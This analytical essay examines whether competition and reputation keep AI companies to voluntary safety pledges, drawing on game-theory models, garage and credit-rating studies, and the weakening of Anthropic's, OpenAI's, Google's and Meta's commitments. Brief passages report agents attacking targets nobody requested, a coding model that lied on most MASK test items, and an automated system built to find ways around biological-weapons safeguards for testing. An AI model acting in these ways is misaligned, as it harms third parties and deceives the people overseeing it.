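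There is better evidence that rankings can get companies to disclose more. In 2025, researchers sent all 13 companies their draft transparency scores and invited corrections. The companies clarified or added information on an average of 19 indicators, raising their scores by about 10 points. Wan and colleagues also report that the index led some companies to describe how they protect their model weights. By then 8 of the 13 had done so, whereas 11 of the 16 White House signers had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. Comparing these figures exaggerates the improvement, because only six companies appear in both studies and four of those had already published something.

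Describing a security measure is also much easier than introducing one. A company that already guards its model weights can earn the point by describing how in a few paragraphs, which may help customers choose a supplier. But neither index can show whether a bad grade led any company to make its models harder to steal. A company can also raise its framework's score by rewriting the framework, and SaferAI's researchers warn that grading may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputations.

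## How competition changes the calculation

A company with no competitors would keep a safety promise if it was likely to lose more from damaged trust than it saved by breaking the promise. Competition gives the company more to gain from breaking it, because skipping a precaution may let it reach the market sooner and take a rival's customers. The company also has more to lose, because customers who stop trusting it can switch to the rival.

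### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two AI developers compete for a market worth B in profit. If they behave alike, each gets half. Taking precautions costs a developer c. If only one developer skips them, it saves c and launches earlier, which raises its market share from a half to s, but it also expects to lose R through damage to its reputation.

If the rival is careful, a developer earns B/2 − c by being careful too and sB − R by skipping the precautions. Being careful pays at least as well when

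**R ≥ c + (s − ½)B.**

Without a rival, R would only have to be as large as c. Suppose B is 100, c is 10 and s is 0.7. With a rival, R has to be at least 30, the sum of the 10 the careless developer saves and the 20 it takes from its rival. R is an expected loss, so if outsiders have only a one in ten chance of catching a careless developer, it has to lose at least 300 when caught, three times the prize. If the prize doubles to 200, R has to be at least 50.

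The outcome also depends on R′, the loss each developer suffers when both skip the precautions. R′ is probably smaller than R, because customers who leave one careless developer would only find another careless one. The table shows what a developer earns if R′ is 15 and R is either 35 or 20.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 40 | 20 |
| Developer is careless, R = 35 | 35 | 35 |
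| Developer is careless, R = 20 | 50 | 35 |

When R is 35, a developer does best by copying its rival, so neither gains by changing alone if both are careful or both are careless. Each will take the precautions only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that its rival will too, so credible evidence that the other will take them could be enough to make both careful.

When R is 20, evidence about the rival doesn't help. Even a developer that is certain its rival will be careful earns 50 by being careless and only 40 by being careful. Both end up careless and earn 35 each, although they would each earn 40 if they could hold each other to the precautions.

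Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described AI safety as a problem of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They worked at OpenAI at the time, so they had direct experience of the pressure. They listed five factors that make cooperation easier, four of which correspond to numbers in the table. Developers are more likely to cooperate if they earn more when both are careful, lose less when only they are careful, gain less when only they are careless, or suffer more when both are careless. The fifth factor is trust between the developers.

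They also warned that launching first may bring little advantage. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the law to become clearer. If being first brings no extra customers, s is 0.5 and R again only has to be 10.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme competition, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its project has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

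Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows anybody's ability, including its own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety equals µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

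**1 − µ/(en),**

or zero if µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely. A larger µ makes it less likely, because differences in ability then matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting safety.

The model has separate formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. When µ is 2, the chance of disaster is:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
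|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

The danger is lowest when the teams know nothing, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The reason is clearest when every team's ability is public. The strongest team always wins, but if it takes too many precautions, the second team has a reason to cut its own safety and overtake. The leader's safety level can therefore be no higher than its lead divided by e. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more lets the leader take every precaution.

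Adding teams to an AI race can make it safer if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters enough relative to risk-taking. Under these conditions, the weakest teams take the biggest risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that one of them wins.

This model leaves out reputation. It includes no customers or officials who could reward a careful team, and one race settles everything, so a careless winner has no later sales to lose. A penalty for low safety would presumably make the teams more careful, but the model can't show by how much. The result about information concerns only the teams' ability, so it isn't an argument against publishing safety tests, which could help outsiders punish a careless team. AI developers currently publish much more about what their systems can do than about how safe they are, and in this model openness about ability makes a race more dangerous.

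Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. They did not model how such an agreement would survive once a team had a reason to break it.

### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds agreements to a model of a race between two companies. A safe company pays a small cost in each of about 100 rounds. An unsafe company avoids the cost and works faster, so it reaches a large final prize first, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

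In the main examples, unsafe companies work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If the chance of disaster is 60%, two safe companies earn about 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn about 31 each. When an unsafe company races a safe one, the unsafe company earns about 61 and the safe one earns less than 1. As in the two-developer example when R is 20, each company earns more by being unsafe whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both were safe.

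If unsafe companies work v times as fast as safe ones, the trap exists only when the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), which is 33% to 78% in the main examples. Above that range, companies become safe without any agreement, and below it, they earn more on average when they all take the risk.

Before the race, the two companies can agree to act safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. If one then breaks the agreement, the other can give up some of its own speed to slow the violator down, or an outside institution can impose the penalty. A company that never agreed faces no penalty.

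The researchers simulated a population of 100 companies that tended to copy the most successful strategies. In the lower part of the range where the trap exists, the most common strategy was to sign the agreement, keep it and punish cheats. Companies using this strategy worked unsafely against any rival that refused to sign, so a rival couldn't exploit them by refusing. When companies lost a lot by punishing a cheat, agreements led to much less unsafe behavior than penalties alone. But some companies signed and cheated, so Han and colleagues stressed the need for an effective penalty and suggested that damage to the cheat's public reputation might serve as one.

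Punishment could also be excessive. When every unsafe company faced a penalty, companies became cautious even at low levels of risk, where, in the model, taking the risk is better for everyone. Voluntary agreements avoided this because companies could decline to sign.

However, "everyone" in this model means only the companies. After a disaster, the unsafe company loses its winnings but the public is unharmed, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If a disaster could also hurt people outside the industry, caution would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk, and the danger of over-regulation would shrink. The model also assumes that companies notice cheating during the race and can quickly slow the cheater down. AI companies' public pledges have no comparable penalty, so the results support enforced pledges but provide little support for pledges alone.

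### Garages that help cars pass

Evidence from older markets shows how real companies respond to rivals. New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010.

The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A regular customer's repairs can be worth more than $2,000 a year, so a garage that honestly fails a car risks losing far more than the price of the test.

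About 93% of cars passed. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after accounting for differences in the cars and neighborhoods. Since only 7% of cars failed, one more rival meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates seemed to keep rising until a garage had around six rivals.

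Bennett and colleagues could not watch mechanics cheat, so they looked for patterns that honest testing wouldn't explain:

- Some garages tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as a city's or a university's, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise when other garages were nearby.
- The effect appeared in cars from 2000 or earlier. It almost disappeared in newer cars, for which stricter rules made it harder to hide a fault by clearing the car's computer.
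- Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did. Forty percent of new garages stopped testing within a year, so they badly needed customers.

Carmakers seem to respond to competition similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared cars' actual emissions with the standards they had to meet. The study's models linked fiercer competition to more cheating.

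The garages' customers wanted the misconduct, and the people who breathed the pollution had no say in where drivers went for a test. AI developers face similar pressure when users want a chatbot with fewer restrictions, but they can also win customers by competing on price.

### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but the borrower pays for them and wants a high one. The agencies have long argued that inflating ratings would be against their own interests because investors would stop trusting them. In 2007 an analyst reported that Standard & Poor's (S&P) claimed "reputation is more important than revenues".

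Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested how well this worked when Fitch became a serious competitor to the two dominant agencies, S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether the older agencies' ratings changed more where Fitch gained more share.

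They found that ratings rose and became less informative. When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies' ratings of companies were 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step. In one comparison, when Fitch's share of the industry was small, companies with low ratings from S&P were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ratings. When Fitch's share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

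Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason, in line with Klein and Leffler's theory, is that a new competitor left the older agencies with less future profit to protect. It is less likely that borrowers were shopping around for the best rating, because S&P and Moody's rate almost all corporate bonds whether or not the borrower pays, which makes a bad rating hard to suppress.

The result is open to dispute, because something else about an industry might have both attracted Fitch and raised the industry's ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to address this problem. They found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt, and they got similar results when they predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, later re-examined the evidence with the same problem in mind.

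The effect of competition may also depend on the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines government credit ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate their ratings to win business.

Becker and Milbourn did not claim that their conclusion applies to every market. They cited research in which competition had good effects on stock analysts, whose pay comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. Investors also learn fairly quickly whether a forecast was right, whereas a bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years. In this respect, an AI developer's precautions against a rare catastrophe are more like bond ratings.

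### Customers who can leave

*Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) makes the best theoretical case for competition. In its model, some firms are always lazy, while others can choose to work hard. Customers see only results, which depend partly on luck.

Suppose a careful firm produces a good result 95% of the time and a lazy one 70% of the time. A customer initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be either. After 20 good results in a row, the customer is 99.8% sure the firm is careful. One bad result lowers this only to 98.7%, because the customer concludes it was probably bad luck.

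A monopoly with an excellent record can start cutting corners and lose little revenue, because customers will pay almost as much as before. Customers can work this out, so they have no reason to believe that it will stay careful forever.

Competition lets a customer compare the firm with its rivals. A firm that is 98.7% likely to be careful looks worse than a similarly priced rival at 99.8%, so it can lose the customer after a small loss of trust. In the outcomes Hörner focuses on, customers leave after a single bad result. Firms work hard to avoid this, and those with long records free of bad results can charge more. Two firms may be enough to create the threat of losing customers. In *Reputation and Turnover*, Rob and Sekiguchi (2004) also studied customers who discipline a firm by switching to its only rival when quality disappoints them.

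The same threat also drives out careful firms that are unlucky. In the example, 40% of careful firms would have at least one bad result in their first ten attempts and lose their customers. This might be tolerable among restaurants, but it would be a serious problem in an industry with only a few capable companies.

Hörner's argument is a reason to expect R to be large in the two-developer example. A careful rival is an alternative for disappointed customers, as Claude was for people who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract. If both developers are careless, customers have no better choice, and the threat of losing them largely disappears.

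Hörner didn't think competition would always have this effect. He thought competition alone was unlikely to make a difference when customers have poor information and firms' control over quality is limited and costly. Tyran reached a related conclusion about goods whose quality customers discover only by using them. Competition alone didn't improve the market, but it helped when customers also had social ties to one another.

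The New York garages fit this theory better than they first appear to. Customers often left garages that failed their cars. When customers can leave, firms have to provide what those customers want and can observe.

### When rivalry helps and when it harms

Competition encourages precautions most when customers can see how safe a product is and care about it. A careful developer might then win customers from a careless one. In the first example, if skipping precautions cut a developer's market share from 50% to 40%, the developer would lose 10 in sales, as much as it saved. Precautions would then cover their cost even if skipping them did no other damage to the developer's reputation.

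A larger prize makes carelessness more tempting, but it can also give a developer more to lose. If R is always 30% of the prize, doubling the prize from 100 to 200 raises R from 30 to 60, above the 50 needed to keep both developers careful. The danger is greatest when most of the prize is available now and future profits won't grow with it. Becker and Milbourn make the same point about rating agencies, which have more reason to cheat during a temporary boom than in a market that will stay large.

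Customers need at least one rival to switch to, but further rivals can weaken each firm's reason to be careful. With ten equal developers instead of two, each has a tenth of the market to protect rather than half. Becker and Milbourn concluded that reputation seems to work best with modest competition. The best number of rivals depends on the market, though, since even one nearby rival made New York's garages more lenient.

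A close race is more dangerous because the leader can lose its position after a short delay. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may have no finish line, just a continuing effort to stay ahead. A company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed in such a race. But a large lead leaves customers without a good alternative, so it could weaken the threat that Hörner describes. Safety would then depend more on the leader's values or on regulators.

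A company short of cash may not survive to benefit from its reputation, and the shortage can also affect how much care it takes over safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies in which firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more injuries at work. It also describes a model in which the effect depends on what a company fears most. A company that mainly fears an accident will bankrupt it may take more care than a richer one, but it takes less if it is more afraid of running out of money because its products don't sell. A start-up that has to impress investors before its cash runs out is probably closer to the second case, even if its founders care a great deal about safety.

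## How AI companies have withdrawn promises under pressure

Since 2024, leading AI developers have weakened or withdrawn several of their best-known promises. Some were pause pledges, which are promises to stop developing or releasing a model if its safeguards are inadequate for its dangers. Others ruled out military work. The companies often blamed competition, but they also faced pressure from governments and investors, and some had learned their promises would be harder to keep than they expected.

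### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) borrowed an idea from biology laboratories, which need stricter precautions to handle more dangerous germs. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and promised to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement for the British government, called this pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

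Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' language models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to do the same.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the pledge. The company dropped it on February 24, 2026, when it published version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, traces how the exceptions for rivals changed over the same period. The last row of the table comes from version 3.4 of the policy, which was still current in December 2026.

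| Version | On pausing | On rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling" | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency" |
| May 2025 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
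| July 2026 | "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | Same as February |

The exception for rivals had therefore existed in some form from the start, and Anthropic had broadened it in October 2024. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under Version 3.0, it instead begins with the safeguards it already has and promises stricter ones mainly if rivals adopt them or fall far behind. It does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety.

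### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

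In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on what it had learned. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results. It therefore couldn't show that the risk was low or persuade governments that it was high. Some future safeguards also looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described security against the most capable government hackers as "currently not possible".

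Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross thresholds within two years that would require a pause, possibly a long one. Staff knew that finding a model had crossed one could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not dangerous enough to require a pause. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but wanted to remove the pressure.

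This problem comes more from who does the testing than from the pledge itself. If an outside body had decided whether a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic's staff would have had less opportunity to skew the result. But competition added to the pressure, since a pause would have put Anthropic at much less of a disadvantage if rivals had paused too.

Other causes are possible:

- **Funding.** Anthropic had raised about $30 billion in the month before the change. Investors who pay that much usually expect rapid growth, and a pledge to stop development could have worried them. There is no public evidence that they asked Anthropic to drop it.
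- **Government demands.** Anthropic published version 3.0 on the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum over military use. Karnofsky's account makes a connection unlikely, because the rewrite had begun long before and the Pentagon's demands had nothing to do with pausing.
- **New laws.** California's fines for breaking a safety framework give developers a reason to promise less. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner framework just before the law took effect. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where breaking them was not illegal.

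Competition was probably necessary for the change but not sufficient. Anthropic had faced strong rivals since 2023 and kept the pledge while doing so required little sacrifice. It withdrew the pledge as the date when it might have to pause approached.

### Competitor conditions at other companies

A competitor condition is a clause that lets a company relax a safety promise if its rivals don't keep a similar one. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI wrote that only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards "can be deployed". When it revised the framework in April 2025, it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

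Under this clause, OpenAI could lower its requirements only after confirming that the rival's release had changed the risk, publicly admitting that it was lowering them, and judging that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival, but that is a low standard, because a company can meet it by being only slightly more careful than a careless competitor.

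Google DeepMind made a similar change. In May 2024 it wrote in its safety framework that if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development" or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework "may depend on whether" other organizations adopted similar protocols. It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless every leading developer uses them, as Anthropic later did.

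Meta's framework of February 2025 included a weaker kind of competitor condition from the start. Meta promised to stop developing a model if its risk was critical, but counted the risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet that definition.

A competitor condition can support cooperation when each developer does best by copying the other, as in one version of the two-developer example. But it works less well as the number of rivals grows. If Anthropic had five close rivals and each independently had a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five did would be about 59%. One developer without them could release the others from their promises. Some developer also has to adopt the strict safeguards first, which a company waiting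 for its rivals won't do.

Companies can sometimes escape a policy without changing it. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026, OpenAI rated a new coding model as highly capable at hacking. Critics thought this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model acting on its own, but OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its text openly, so outsiders could see what it had given up.

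### Honest revision or broken promise?

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In version 3.0, it wrote that if a careful company did so, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do leading safety research. Anthropic also argues that honestly revising a promise is better than leaving in place one it can't keep. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept the pledge, it could have paused and fallen behind, or later used the exception for rivals, which would have given it a reason to understate how much danger its own model added. They preferred the open change, although they first reacted negatively.

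Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and added new duties. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover the models it sells and its most dangerous internal models. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but not binding. Karnofsky expected modest goals to work better than daunting ones. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards, though Anthropic itself set the goal and judged that it had been met.

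Critics replied that people had relied on the pledge. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as a binding commitment. Another wrote that people had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably partly true but was surprised by how few specific examples critics gave. Critics also pointed out that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public, and that Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, had a similar financial interest.

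The defense is more convincing about what Anthropic should have done in 2026 than about whether it broke a promise. Pausing alone may well have been unwise. But Anthropic had presented its policy as a firm commitment for more than two years, and Karnofsky conceded that the company was responsible for the impression that it would pause whatever its rivals did. During that time, the pledge could help Anthropic attract customers and recruits without the company ever having to pause.

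Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic was doing too little to push for regulation that would bind every company, given its own argument that the real problem is that no company can act alone.

### What reputation did for the pause pledge

The pledge did influence Anthropic while it lasted. To meet its own standard for dangerous biological knowledge, the company built filters that block harmful questions and answers, and introduced them in May 2025. Karnofsky thought Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without something like the policy. The original plan relied partly on fear of embarrassment, since he had expected companies to work hard to meet a standard they had set in public. The filters cost money and annoyed some customers, but they didn't stop Anthropic from releasing models.

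Fear of criticism may also have delayed the withdrawal. Karnofsky had pushed for it for a year and wished it had happened much faster, though a complicated rewrite could take that long for ordinary reasons. The evidence is clearer that criticism softened the wording afterward. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers had asked for clarification and added that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, though this didn't restore any obligation.

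The small community that follows AI safety closely noticed most. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now thought AI companies' safety promises were worthless. That could hurt other developers too, because anyone who stops believing Anthropic has little reason to believe a less cautious company.

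Most customers either didn't notice or didn't mind. Within days of the change, Claude was gaining users because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. With so many new customers, any lost over the pause pledge would be hard to detect. In the same week, the company had given up one promise and kept another despite serious consequences. The promise it kept concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are easy to understand, and Anthropic could point to a specific demand it had refused. The pause pledge depended on technical thresholds that even its own experts found hard to apply.

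Punishing companies for every revision can lead them to promise less. Karnofsky would have argued for a far less ambitious first policy if it had been clear that people would treat later changes as dishonorable. Critics can reduce this problem by judging whether a change makes people safer, but they can't remove it, because a promise won't restrain a company that can abandon it without consequence.

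### Google's weapons pledge

The longest-running case began with a staff protest at Google. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify people and vehicles in drone video. Journalists revealed in March 2018 that Google was helping. Thousands of employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," and about a dozen resigned. On June 1 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published its AI Principles, which included a list of forbidden applications.

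Google had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, but internal emails obtained by journalists described hopes that the work would grow to $250 million a year. Even that was small for a company with revenue of more than $100 billion. Losing skilled AI researchers could have cost Google much more, so the decision fits the reputation model well. The promise was also limited, because Google said at the time that it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and recruitment.

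That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certificates. Because it lacked those certificates, it's hard to know how much business Google gave up because of its pledge. By December 2022 Google had changed course and was sharing a later Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

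On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of forbidden applications. Other developers had already relaxed their own rules:

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned uses that included "military and warfare" | January 2024: removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to "develop or use weapons" |
| Meta | Banned "military, warfare" uses of its Llama models | November 2024: made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
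| Google | Would not build "weapons or other technologies" whose main purpose is to injure people | February 2025: promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights |

Anthropic also loosened its rules in 2024, when it allowed selected government agencies to use Claude for purposes such as analyzing foreign intelligence. It still prohibited weapons design.

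Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the change in a joint post. They described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share democratic values should support national security. Unlike Kaplan's concern about rival companies, their argument was partly about rival countries. Google also had a commercial reason, because the Pentagon was becoming a large customer for AI. By July 2025, the Pentagon had offered Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

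Employees' weaker bargaining position probably made the decision easier. Google had laid off about 12,000 people in 2023, and in 2024 it fired around 50 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In May 2024, about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but Google kept them. Employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to threaten to leave, and those who objected to military work had fewer places to go because other leading developers also had military customers.

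Granovetter's model may help explain the order of events. A company that abandons a norm alone attracts most of the criticism, but by the time Google acted, two of its main rivals had already done so. Human rights groups and some employees objected, and the press covered the story widely. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 7% of its market value the next day, but the more likely reason is that it had just reported disappointing cloud computing growth and much higher spending plans.

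Reputation therefore seems to have stopped Google from working on Maven and kept the written pledge in place for more than six years, although Google returned to military work before it changed the pledge. Google DeepMind published the update to its safety framework, with the new competitor condition, on the same day that Google changed the weapons pledge, but the update attracted much less attention.

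### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on September 12 that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models so that work on safety could keep up. He was calling for something close to what Anthropic had given up in February. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favorably within days.

New knowledge was one cause. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei still thought a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause had come too early. But the situation had changed because AI systems were now helping to build their successors and, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Pressure from staff may have been another cause. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on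 safety* (2026), the statements came shortly after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity.

The proposals depended on different things:

| Proposal | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops | Nothing. Amodei committed Anthropic to it alone, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same |
| Common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | Agreement among the leading developers, with help from the US and other democratic governments |
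| A federal safety framework, which Altman welcomed | Legislation, though Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for it, or for an antitrust exemption, to work on safety |
| International limits on dangerous uses and on AI that improves itself | Cooperation from China, which Amodei admitted would be difficult |

The companies were willing to let evaluators in unilaterally, but a slowdown depended on others. Anthropic had made the same distinction in version 3.0, between what it would do alone and what it recommended for everyone.

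Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race, had just reported two profitable quarters and was about to go public. A general slowdown might protect its lead. However, the leader also has the most sales to lose from a delay, and a company that is behind has less credibility when it asks others to wait. Anthropic's position is a reason to examine the details of its proposals, but it can't show whether Amodei was sincere.

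The White House was less enthusiastic. On September 29 it brought technology executives together to sign the Joint Commitment, whose terms Basu (2026) summed up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The voluntary accord covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These measures check how carefully a company works but don't limit how fast it builds new models. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to make the accord binding.

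### A delay that Anthropic chose

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from its model-building teams. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the decision.

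Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against the view that a developer will never slow down alone. Karnofsky wrote in February that no frontier company would pause or slow by a significant amount because of a policy like Anthropic's. He could still be right about policies, since six weeks may not count as significant and Amodei presented the delay as a choice. But Anthropic gave up time and staff without depending on rivals to do the same.

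Reputation could have contributed. Earlier that month, more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Coxon was among the speakers. A few days before that, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, explained why such opinions matter to the business. He writes that many recruits join because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, though he gives no figures and has an interest in the conclusion. If he is right, a loss of trust among safety researchers would weaken both Anthropic's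 recruiting and its influence on rivals.

Anthropic may also have found it easier to delay because its share sale was complete and a pause could no longer spoil it. Its shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement, so the delay doesn't seem to have put investors off. They may have liked the caution, but some may have bought shares because of rumors that weekend that Anthropic had found a powerful new way to break encryption.

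Anthropic planned to do much less than it wanted the law to require. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself would try waiting 14 days.

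## What makes a voluntary norm hold

Anthropic can end the delay it announced in November whenever it likes. Evidence from other industries suggests that a voluntary promise is more likely to last with outside support, such as a credible threat of legislation, independent checks or penalties for breaking it. Companies that want to penalize each other for broken promises can do so only if antitrust law allows it.

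### The threat of law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves because they expect a government to step in if they don't. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The people who suffer from the pollution then decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes money and effort, so if the companies have already done enough, a campaign is no longer worthwhile and the law never passes.

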